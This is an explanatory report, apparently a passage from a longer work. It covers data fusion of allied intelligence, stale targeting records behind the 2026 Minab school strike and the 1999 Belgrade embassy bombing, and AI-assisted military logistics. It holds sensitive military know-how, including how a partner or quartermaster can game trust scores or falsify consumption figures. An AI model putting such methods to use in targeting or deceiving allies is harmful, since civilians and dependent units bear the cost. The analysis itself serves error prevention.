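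Covariance intersection can produce a less precise estimate than the partners' reports would support. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them could halve the variance, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. For two reports of a convoy's position, each with a standard error of 100 m, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 71 m, while covariance intersection gives 100 m. *State Estimation* (2026) calls this a drawback, because the method can't use whatever independent information the partners have.

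Covariance intersection, which doesn't assume that the partners' errors are independent, still gives a more useful position than either partner's report alone when the partners are accurate in different directions. Suppose partner A's error is 50 m east–west and 200 m north–south, and partner B's is the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 69 m in each direction, compared with 49 m if the program could assume independence.

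The method protects against overlap but not against partners that lie about their error. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) notes that the guarantee holds only if each partner's stated error is at least as large as its real one. When two partners estimate a single quantity, such as a distance along a road, the program minimises the error by giving all the weight to the partner that claims the smaller error. A partner that falsely claims an error of 20 m would displace an honest one that reports 100 m. The receiving side therefore has to set the error figures itself, based on each partner's record, or at least enforce a minimum.

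### Discounting and trust scores

Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets an analyst assign part of her belief to "don't know" instead of dividing all of it between "occupied" and "empty". If she doubts a source, she can discount its report by moving some of the belief to "don't know". Suppose a partner's report puts 0.8 on "occupied" and 0.2 on "don't know". If she considers the partner 80% reliable, she multiplies the 0.8 by 0.8 and moves the remainder, which leaves 0.64 on "occupied" and 0.36 on "don't know".

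Discounting helps most when partners contradict each other. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh's well-known objection to Dempster's rule for combining reports, one partner is 99% sure that a unit is armour and another is 99% sure that it is infantry. Each gives the remaining 1% to artillery. The rule discards the contradictions and so makes artillery certain, although both partners thought it very unlikely. With each partner discounted to 80% reliability, artillery gets less than 1%, and armour and infantry get 44% each.

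When several reports come through one partner, the order in which a program discounts and combines them affects the result. If it discounts each "occupied" report separately and then combines them, belief rises from 0.64 after one report to 0.87 after two and 0.99 after five. This repeats the mistake of treating a suspect channel as a slightly worse sensor. If it combines the partner's reports first and discounts the result once, belief never exceeds 0.8, however many reports arrive. Combining first suits a doubt about the partner as a whole, while discounting first suits separate doubts about each observation. Neither order corrects double counting between partners, because Dempster's rule assumes independent sources.

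The 80% has to come from somewhere, and many systems would learn it from the partner's record. A simple trust score is:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\text{correct reports} + 1}{\text{all checked reports} + 2}$$

A new partner's score starts at 50% and rises or falls with each report that someone checks. A militia that has sent 98 correct reports on road conditions and checkpoints would have a score of 99%. If it then falsely reports that a rival's house holds enemy missiles, the program also gives that tip a score of 99%. If staff discover the lie, the militia's score falls only to 98%.

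A program could give recent reports more weight. If each new report cuts the weight of all the earlier ones by a tenth, the militia's score starts at about 92% and a lie lowers it to 83%. Ten more honest reports about roads recover almost two-thirds of the loss, so a patient partner can lie every few weeks and still keep a high score. The score falls only if somebody catches the lie. If the militia's own commander is the only person who can say who was in the house, he will confirm the tip and the score will rise.

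A better method is to score routine reports separately from those in which the partner has a stake. The militia would then start at 50% on the missile tip, because it has no record on claims of that kind. But the program can't sort the reports by itself. Someone who knows the local feuds has to mark who gains if the claim is true, and a newly arrived headquarters may not have such a person.

### Protecting sources while checking for overlap

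Partners have good reasons to hide where a report came from. A CIA email before Powell's speech warned that if Curveball were exposed, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. The BND agreed to public use of his claims on condition that the US protected the source.

The secrecy also prevented checks. At least two foreign services held Curveball's reports, so an analyst who didn't know their origin could have mistaken them for independent findings from two allies. Secrecy caused another problem with an INC-linked source whose report had seemed to support Curveball. Defense HUMINT declared this source a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise his reporting, and the text did not always make clear that it was his. His claim reappeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT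 official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but told the commission he hadn't realised the information came from this source.

A stable code number for each source would have helped without revealing a name. It lets the receiver group one partner's reports by source and find all of a source's reports if that source turns out to be lying. It doesn't show when two partners are using the same source, because each partner will assign a different number.

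Two services can check whether they share an informant by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Comparing plain hashes of the names would protect them poorly, because a service with a list of a country's residents could hash every name on it and look for matches. Both methods miss an informant who uses a different name with each service, as someone selling the same story twice probably would. When there is a match, each service also learns that its informant works for the other, which could put him in danger.

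Partners can help without identifying the material their estimates might share, if they can limit how much of their error comes from it. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) develops a form of covariance intersection for cases where part of the error structure is known. The method separates the error that two estimates might share from the error that is certainly independent. If the two partners tracking the convoy can say that at most half of each one's variance comes from possibly shared material, the combined error falls from 100 m to 87 m.

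If a partner won't disclose even that much, the receiver can treat all of the partner's reports on a subject as coming from one source and cap their combined weight. This will sometimes undervalue reports from an ally with several good informants. The ally can correct that by showing that the informants are separate people, and it knows better than the receiver whether the extra weight is worth the risk to them.

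## Using late reports and old records

An ally's report of a convoy's position can be accurate and still mislead, because the ally may need an hour to translate it and clear it for release, and by then the convoy has moved on. To work out where the convoy is now, software has to use the event time (when somebody saw the convoy), not the arrival time (when the report reached the system).

### Adding a late report to a track

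For example, a convoy might be driving east along a road at 30 km/h. A drone detects it at kilometre 0 at 12:00, and a radar detects it at kilometre 10 at 12:20. At 12:25 a message arrives from a patrol that saw the convoy cross a bridge at kilometre 5 at 12:10. The tracking program now estimates that the convoy is at kilometre 12.5.

If the program treats the patrol's message as current, the convoy seems to have driven 5 km backwards in five minutes. A program that moves its estimate halfway towards each new report would put the convoy at kilometre 8.75, almost 4 km behind its real position. A program that tests each report against its prediction would probably reject the message. If it also kept trust scores, it would lower the patrol's score even though the patrol had been right.

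A program that uses the event time can reprocess the track by returning to the estimate it saved just before 12:10, adding the patrol's sighting and rerunning everything that came afterwards, including the radar report. The result is the same as if the message had arrived on time. Reprocessing can also correct mistakes about which report belonged to which vehicle, for example if the late sighting shows that there were two convoys and the program had assumed one. The program needs more memory to keep old reports and estimates for every track, and more computing time to redo the calculations.

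Correcting backwards is cheaper. The program works out from its current track where the convoy was at 12:10, compares that with the patrol's sighting, and applies part of the difference to the current position:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{now}} + \frac{C}{P_{\text{then}} + R}\,(z - \hat{x}_{\text{then}})$$

z is the position the patrol reported, and R is the variance of the patrol's error. The program's estimate for 12:10 is $\hat{x}_{\text{then}}$, with error variance $P_{\text{then}}$. C is the covariance between the program's error at 12:10 and its error now, so it is large when an error at 12:10 would still strongly affect the current estimate. If the standard error is 500 m for the program's estimate and 100 m for the patrol's, and C is 0.1 square km, the fraction is 0.1/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.38. If the patrol saw the convoy 400 m west of the program's estimate for 12:10,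 the program moves its current estimate 154 m west.

Yaakov Bar-Shalom derived an exact form of this correction in *Update with Out-of-Sequence Measurements in Tracking* (2002). Programs often approximate it when many other reports have arrived between the late report's observation and its arrival. Unlike reprocessing, the correction doesn't revisit earlier decisions about which report belonged to which vehicle.

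The program can also discard the late report, which often loses very little accuracy. Suppose its estimate of the convoy's position at 12:20 is accurate to within 100 m, and the convoy's movement over ten minutes can be predicted only to within about 1 km. An equally accurate sighting from 12:10 would reduce the error only from 100 m to 99.5 m.

But the patrol may also have seen red crosses on the trucks, which matter as much at 12:25 as they did at 12:10. A program should therefore have separate age limits for information about where a vehicle is and what it is.

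All of this depends on correct clocks. If the patrol's clock is five minutes out, the convoy's position will be wrong by 2.5 km. A false satellite signal can shift a receiver's clock as well as its position.

### How old the picture is

Engineers define the age of information as the time since the event time of the newest report received. If a drone photographs a road every 30 minutes and staff take 10 minutes to process each picture, the information is 10 minutes old when a picture arrives, 40 minutes old just before the next one arrives, and 25 minutes old on average.

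A vehicle able to move at 30 km/h can be up to 20 km away after 40 minutes, so it may be anywhere in an area of:

$$\pi \times \left(30 \times \tfrac{40}{60}\right)^2 = \pi \times 20^2 \approx 1{,}257 \text{ square km}$$

Halving the delay to 20 minutes cuts the area to a quarter, 314 square km. Both areas are upper limits, because vehicles mostly follow roads and rarely drive in a straight line at top speed. A map could show this uncertainty by drawing a circle that grows until the next report, whereas a fixed symbol at the last known position looks the same however old the report is.

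Sending more reports doesn't always make the information fresher. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser analysed this problem in *Real-Time Status: How Often Should One Update?* (2012). For a link that sends reports in the order they come in, with random gaps between reports and random sending times, the average age is:

$$S\left(1 + \frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho}\right)$$

S is the average time needed to send one report, and ρ is the share of the link's capacity in use. If S is one minute, the results are:

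| Reports sent every ten minutes | Average age of the information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 minutes |
| 5 | 3.5 minutes |
| 9 | 10.2 minutes |

Sending one report every ten minutes leaves long gaps between updates, but sending nine in that time means the reports spend most of their time in a queue. Sending the newest report first helps with positions, because a new position replaces the previous one. It is a bad rule for reports of separate events, since a warning about children in a building could wait behind a stream of newer truck positions.

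### Setting expiry dates for stored records

The newest information about a building may be years old. A stale record is a database entry that was once true but that nobody has checked recently enough to know whether it still is.

If sites change use at a steady rate of 2% a year and don't change back, the share of records still correct after t years is $e^{-0.02t}$. After seven years that is 87%, so a planner with a list of 1,000 sites has about 131 wrong records and can't tell which they are. The 2% is only an illustration, and many changes would do no harm, such as a barracks becoming an army warehouse.

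The same formula gives an expiry date. If λ is the yearly rate of change and p is the highest acceptable chance that the record is wrong, the record should expire after:

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{\lambda}$$

| Record | Assumed rate of change | Expiry for p = 1% | Expiry for p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 0.5% a year | 2 years | 10 years |
| Building on a base | 2% a year | 6 months | 2.6 years |
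| Rented warehouse | 20% a year | 18 days | 3 months |
| Field headquarters | 20% a day | 72 minutes | 6 hours |

A single expiry date for a whole database would be far too late for entries on a field headquarters or needlessly early for entries on a runway. An entry with no date should count as expired.

Expired records should stay in the database. Planners should not be able to strike a site with an expired "military" label until someone has rechecked it, and a site with an expired "hospital" label should stay protected until someone shows that the hospital has closed.

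How often staff should recheck a record in peacetime depends on the cost of a check, c, and the cost of having the record wrong for a year, h. If they check every T years, the record is wrong for about λT/2 of the time on average. The total yearly cost, c/T + hλT/2, is lowest when:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{h\lambda}}$$

A site that changes four times as often as another therefore needs checking only twice as often. This rule works for routine upkeep, when an error in a record mostly wastes people's time. Once planners put a site on a target list, an error can get people killed, so staff should check the site again just before the strike, even if its record has not expired.

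If 2% of sites change each year, checking all 1,000 the day before leaves about a 5% chance that any has changed since. If each check took 30 minutes, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or 25 hours for each of 20 analysts. This assumes that recent images of every site already exist.

A check should count only if someone compares the site's record with newer evidence and answers the relevant question, such as how people now use the building. Opening an entry and saving it again should not reset its age. The database therefore needs to store the date of the evidence as well as the date of the last edit.

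### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest public account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who described a series of small failures.

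The Pentagon has apparently not released the inquiry's report. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command (Centcom) in April, according to a CNN story republished by Egypt Independent. An official told CNN that the report had been delayed since then because failures going back years needed further investigation. Centcom's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In September, officials cited by Bloomberg called it almost complete. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), published on 22 November, covers Iran's court cases in the US and four European countries and doesn't mention the report's release.

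Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to nearly 200. Bloomberg's September article gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Its June report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), gives nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gives at least 175. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168, but adds that the local prosecutor later counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils.

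CNN reports that Iranian state media gave a much higher number of children, 168, plus 14 adults. Since other Iranian accounts give 168 as the total, someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Accounts also differ on the number of missiles, with Bloomberg reporting two and Just Security describing three strikes on the compound.

### Why the record stayed wrong

The school stood on land that had been part of a base of the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images found that builders had apparently finished the dividing walls by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and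 play markings on the ground.

The US targeting database still labelled the building a Guards facility. Targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated for seven years, according to a New York Times report cited by Bloomberg. The age of the images can't fully explain the error, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and soccer pitch that were there in 2018. Either the picture was older than reported, or nobody used it to check what the building was for. The label probably dated from before the fence went up, which would make it older than the picture. A single "last updated" date could have hidden that difference.

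One intelligence analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the database that the military uses to develop targets. The New York Times reported that the analyst also told one other person. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the targeting database.

That database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. It covers foreign installations and forces, and holds the target lists and the no-strike lists. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is responsible for MIDB, plans to replace it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, which will automate more of the work.

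Both systems are now in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, two months after the strike, and the doctrine still names MIDB as the authoritative source. People familiar with the platforms told Bloomberg that at least two systems analysts use to record remarks on images have historically not been connected to MIDB.

MARS might have transferred the 2019 remark, but a new database doesn't supply the staff and images needed to check old entries. In the mid-2010s, some US targeting data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017 the agencies began updating several thousand outdated North Korean targets. They had to order new satellite images, and updating the critical information alone took more than a year. Analysts could not update all the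 information before the strikes on Iran, according to The New Arab, which cites CNN's sources.

### The last chances to catch the error

Planners entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used to take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

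Making target lists faster could in principle have left more time to check each site. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel, pointed out that the US chose when to start the war. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* quotes her distinguishing a rush to hit pre-planned targets from a response to an attack, when there is no time to plan. The school was a fixed site, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it had to be hit on the first morning.

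US doctrine lets a commander order a further step called target vetting, in which officials check the intelligence behind each target. They look at new images and at any disagreement over what the site is. The step is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it on the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ordered vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If it did, the failure is harder to explain, because vetting is meant to bring up disagreements like the 2019 remark.

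Specialists in civilian harm might also have noticed. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

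No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because there were too few specialists, but officials said the military had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, though they were never mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have raised questions about Minab. It seems likely, since a specialist mapping civilian life around the base would have looked for schools, and this school had had an online presence for years, according to Just Security. But a specialist who relied only on MIDB would have seen the site listed as a naval facility.

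### The dispute over blame

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argues against blaming the software. His sources, who include former military officials, said the base was probably on a target list people had built over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not known fixed sites. They thought human reviewers would have checked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti adds that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters had found in Iranian business listings.

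Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some had expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this.

Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also said that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand tools like Maven differently from how the contract describes them.

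These accounts are compatible. The wrong label came from people and databases, and it was probably older than Project Maven, which began in 2017. No public account says that an AI model classified a current image of the school as a base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. But if staff skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, their reliance on the software helped leave the error uncorrected.

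Albergotti's claim that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake is weaker. An AI model that receives only the old label will repeat it. To find the school, somebody had to give the model recent images or internet access and ask it to look for changes. An ordinary program without AI could have given the warning that staff expected. If the record included the date of the evidence, the program could have compared it with the date of the planned strike and marked the site as unchecked for seven years.

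The public evidence therefore suggests that the error began with a human and database failure, and that over-reliance on Maven may have contributed. Judging how much that reliance mattered would require knowing what dates Maven showed for the Minab site, what staff had learned in training about its warnings, and which checks they dropped. The Pentagon's report may include these details.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

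A UN fact-finding mission reached a similar view on legal grounds in September. It found that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report isn't binding. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that people might never be able to say what happened.

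### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

US forces made a similar mistake long before Maven. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a B-2 bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away.

CIA director George Tenet explained the error to a congressional committee that July. The CIA had the right street address for the agency, but an officer estimated its position from addresses on parallel streets, a method far too rough for aiming a bomb. The military then checked the position against its databases, which still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer doubted the target and telephoned colleagues before the strike, but it went ahead. China rejected the explanation. In 2000 the CIA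 dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

In Belgrade, the intended target was genuine but the coordinates were wrong, and the outdated record was the one that should have protected the embassy. In Minab, the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, but the record of that building was outdated. Checking every target before a strike would address the Minab error. Addressing the Belgrade error would also require regular checks of protected sites, because an embassy can move without any change to the target list.

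The Belgrade case supports those who doubt that AI caused the Minab strike. One of them, the blogger dolos, writes in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that the military more likely made an old-fashioned mistake, though Maven and Claude may have made the rush to 1,000 targets possible. Such an error doesn't require haste either. By Tenet's account, the procurement agency was the only target the CIA itself proposed in the whole campaign.

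But tempo still affects how many people die. If one strike in 1,000 involved a fatal error of this kind, a force that hit 20 targets a day would make one every 50 days on average, while a force that hit 1,000 a day would average one every day.

### Changes to Maven since the strike

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. Centcom has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

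Catching some anomalies is weak evidence of how many the tools miss. Suppose they review 1,000 seven-year-old records, of which 131 are wrong. If they catch 90% of the wrong records and mistakenly flag 10% of the sound ones, staff will have 205 flags to examine, 87 of them false alarms. The tools will miss the other 13 wrong records, and staff may trust those more than before because the software has reviewed them.

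Some targeting experts want targets checked automatically against public sources such as Google Maps, and in June the Pentagon introduced an AI project with a similar aim. Such a check could well have flagged the Minab school. It would be less likely to catch a clinic that opened last month and isn't on any map yet, so a lack of public evidence of civilians shouldn't count as confirmation that a site is military.

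Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. If an analyst takes a flagged school off one target list and nobody corrects MIDB, the next planner who draws on MIDB will get the old label. The correction would exist only in a separate system, as the 2019 remark did. Each confirmed flag should therefore produce a request for a named person to correct MIDB, and the site should stay off every target list until that person has made the change.

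## Planning supply with wrong or late stock data

A planner can correct an outdated record of his own supplies more easily than an outdated record of an Iranian building, because he can ask the depot for a count. But he has to think to ask, and armed forces now want software that sends supplies without waiting for a request.

US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo for the whole US military. In March, its commander told senators that it was changing from a "pull" system, in which units ask for supplies, to a "push" system that delivers them before units ask (Reed, 2026, *Statement of General Randall Reed*). Requests can expose errors in the stock database, because a unit that is running low will ask for more even if headquarters' records show it has enough. Without requests, a wrong stock figure can lead directly to a wrong delivery.

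### What the planning tools do

| Task | How the program does it | What a wrong or late record can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | Estimates future use from past use, the size of the force and its plans | Too much for one unit, too little for another |
| Choose routes | Gives each leg a cost in time, fuel and danger, then finds the cheapest path | A convoy arrives at a bridge that closed yesterday |
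| Allocate transport | Matches trucks, ships and aircraft to loads so that the most important needs come first | An aircraft flies in to collect cargo that has already left |
| Compare plans | Runs each plan through a simulation and scores the result | The winning plan relies on fuel that isn't there |

Comparing more plans can make the best plan's score more overstated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that the option with the highest score often owes part of that score to errors in its favor. If several plans are equally good and independent data errors shift each score by a standard deviation of 10%, the top-scoring of three plans will look about 8% better than it is, on average, and the top-scoring of thirty about 20% better. Running each plan through a simulator a thousand times doesn't help if every run starts from the same wrong stock figure.

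### Tools built during the war with Iran

When the war began in February 2026, Transcom seated data scientists beside the staff in its operations centre and gave them 24 hours to produce a first version of each tool. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that they built about 33 in two weeks, all inside Maven. Her source is Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer. One tool searched State Department cables for news that affected transport, such as limits on flying over a country. Another went through a day's aircraft and cargo movements and showed Reed in about 15 seconds what had moved and how much of it was late. Samuelson said this used to take four or five people hours.

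The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) adds that other tools used munitions data to anticipate demand and filled gaps in fuel and maintenance data. About half of the 33 tools were still in use in the autumn. All of this comes from Samuelson, and nobody has independently confirmed the number of tools or the time saved.

The staff's decision to keep half of the tools suggests that those were useful, but it is weak evidence that their answers were right. For instance, a summary based on entry dates would show a punctual delivery as late if a clerk logged it three days afterwards. The gap-filling tools also need care, because an estimated fuel level can look just like a measured one. Unless the software labels it as an estimate, the next forecast will use it as a measurement.

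The war also forced changes that no forecast could have avoided. *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Iranian attacks shut down the Middle East logistics hub the US Navy had relied on for 25 years. The Navy replaced it with commercial tankers that cycled in and out of the area and refuelled ships at sea. Transcom sent aircraft through other airfields and spread out its fuel stores. In DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), Reed credited "smart" systems with speeding up the choice of options but gave no example of a decision they changed.

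### Thunderforge and TyrOS

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit ordered the planning system Thunderforge from Scale AI in March 2025. Its intended uses at the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific include allocating resources across a whole theatre of war (Defense One, 2025). The Indo-Pacific command planned to use it in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which staff face a simulated enemy (*Defense One's INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*).

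The best-known figure for Thunderforge, 36% faster planning, comes from Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for a booklet the company wrote for military planners. *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) attributes the figure to independent tests by an unnamed leading defence research organisation, and says the teams' work was at least as good as that of control groups.

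The test used control groups, which makes it better evidence than a demonstration, but it measured mission analysis, an early step in which a staff works out what its orders require. If that step takes a quarter of the planning time, doing it in 36% less time shortens planning by 9%. The summary doesn't mention false or outdated stock data in the tests. Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, published on Scale AI's own site in January, that the company's agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight, so this was still a plan at that point.

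TyrOS, from Rune Technologies, is meant to keep working when a unit loses contact with headquarters. Military Aerospace's *Army awards $99 million contract for AI-enabled TyrOS logistics platform* describes it as combining supply, transport, maintenance and personnel data. According to ExecutiveBiz, the company says TyrOS helps users track supplies and anticipate shortages over poor connections, and that several Army and Marine Corps units have it. Rune Technologies also reports that commanders used it to track food, water and fuel for thousands of troops at Balikatan 26, an exercise in the Philippines. Neither the contract nor the exercise shows how close its forecasts came to what the troops consumed.

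A rival product, Gallatin AI's Navigator, is also unproven. Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* (2026) reports that an Army corps will test it in exercises over 18 months.

A supply-planning program has to estimate a silent unit's stock from its usual rate of use. Units often fall silent because they are under attack, which is also when they use the most supplies. If a unit that normally uses 100 tonnes a day uses 200 in heavy fighting, then after three days without contact headquarters will overestimate the unit's stock by 300 tonnes.

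When a unit reconnects with headquarters, both may have recorded the same delivery. A program that simply adds their entries together will count it twice. Giving each delivery a unique number prevents this.

### Reordering from an old count

When should a unit order more? The standard rule is to order when stock falls to the amount it expects to use before the delivery arrives, plus a margin for heavy use:

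$$\text{reorder point} = \mu L + z\,\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

Here μ is average daily use, σ is its standard deviation, L is the delivery time in days, and z sets the level of protection (1.645 for 95%). The square root appears because heavy and light days partly cancel out, if each day's use is independent of the others.

Suppose a unit uses 100 tonnes a day with a standard deviation of 20, and a delivery takes four days. The reorder point is 400 + 1.645 × 20 × 2, or about 466 tonnes. If the unit orders at that point, there is a 95% chance that its stock will last until the delivery.

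Now suppose the screen shows 466 tonnes, but that count is three days old and nothing has arrived since. The unit has used about 300 tonnes in that time, so about 166 are left, enough for roughly 1.7 days. The delivery will arrive in four days, so the unit will go without supplies for more than two days, although the planner followed the rule exactly.

If the planner knows that counts reach him three days late, the stock has to last seven days from the count, not four. He replaces L with L plus the delay:

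$$100 \times 7 + 1.645 \times 20 \times \sqrt{7} \approx 787 \text{ tonnes}$$

The unit will already have used about 300 of the 787 tonnes when the planner places the order, so most of the increase is not extra stock. On average, the unit will still have 487 tonnes, only 21 more than with a current count. A known three-day delay therefore requires about five hours' worth of extra stock.

The planner may know only that the count is about three days old. If the standard deviation of its age is one day, he has to add that uncertainty to the ordinary variation in use:

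$$700 + 1.645 \times \sqrt{7 \times 20^2 + 100^2 \times 1^2} \approx 886 \text{ tonnes}$$

| What the planner knows about the count | Order when the record shows | Average real stock at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is current | 466 tonnes | 466 tonnes | 95% protection |
| He thinks it is current, but it is three days old | 466 tonnes | 166 tonnes | Almost certain shortage |
| It is three days old | 787 tonnes | 487 tonnes | 95% protection |
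| It is three days old, give or take a day | 886 tonnes | 586 tonnes | 95% protection |

If planners don't know a stock figure's age to within a day, they need 99 tonnes of extra supplies, nearly five times as much as a known delay requires. Putting a date beside each stock figure is much cheaper than providing those supplies.

A planner who discovers the mistake with 166 tonnes left can cut use to about 41 tonnes a day or find a faster delivery. To restore the 95% protection, the faster delivery would have to arrive within one day, because the 466 tonnes were enough for four days from the count and three have passed.

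### False consumption figures

False data does more harm during a shortage, because extra supplies for one unit come out of another's share. Suppose a depot can send out 180 tonnes a day, and two brigades, North and South, need 100 tonnes each. The program divides supplies in proportion to reported use, so with accurate reports each brigade gets 90 tonnes. If North's reports falsely show 200 tonnes a day, North gets 120 and South gets 60. North then receives 20 tonnes a day more than it needs, while South is 40 short.

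A false stock figure could come from an enemy with access to the supply database, or from a quartermaster who fears a shortage and wants extra stock. *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* (Aguirre, 2026) lists malware in supply databases among the threats, along with false navigation signals that misdirect convoys. Reed warned in September that enemies could manipulate algorithms and lead planners into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (DefenseScoop, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026). Neither Aguirre nor Reed cites a case of this happening.

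Simple bookkeeping can catch a large lie, because a unit can't use more than its starting stock plus what it has received. If North began with 466 tonnes and receives 120 a day, its claim to use 200 a day becomes impossible on the sixth day. A smaller lie takes longer to catch: if North claims to use 130 tonnes a day, it receives about 102 a day, and its claim doesn't become impossible until the seventeenth day. South receives 78 tonnes a day in the meantime.

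The program can also make the error grow even if nobody lies again. South can use only the 60 tonnes it receives, so it truthfully reports using 60. A program that treats this as South's need will send it about 42 tonnes next, and even less after that. To prevent this, the software has to record what a unit requested as well as what it used. But requests are easier to inflate, so neither figure is reliable alone.

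### How over-ordering spreads

Small errors also grow as orders pass from a unit to its depot and on to the supplier. Suppose a unit's daily use rises from 100 to 110 tonnes and the unit assumes the change will last. It orders 150 tonnes: 110 to replace what it used, plus 10 for each of the four days a delivery takes. The depot sees orders rise by 50 tonnes and does the same calculation, ordering 150 plus four times 50, or 350 tonnes. A 10% rise in use has more than tripled the order that reaches the supplier. If the extra 10 tonnes were a typing error, the supplier has sent 250 tonnes that nobody needed and tied up trucks that other units may have needed.

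Supply researchers call this the bullwhip effect. Real planners usually average several days of demand, which softens it. Chen, Drezner, Ryan and colleagues worked out by how much in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000). If each level forecasts from the average of the last p days, then:

$$\frac{\text{variance of orders}}{\text{variance of demand}} \ge 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

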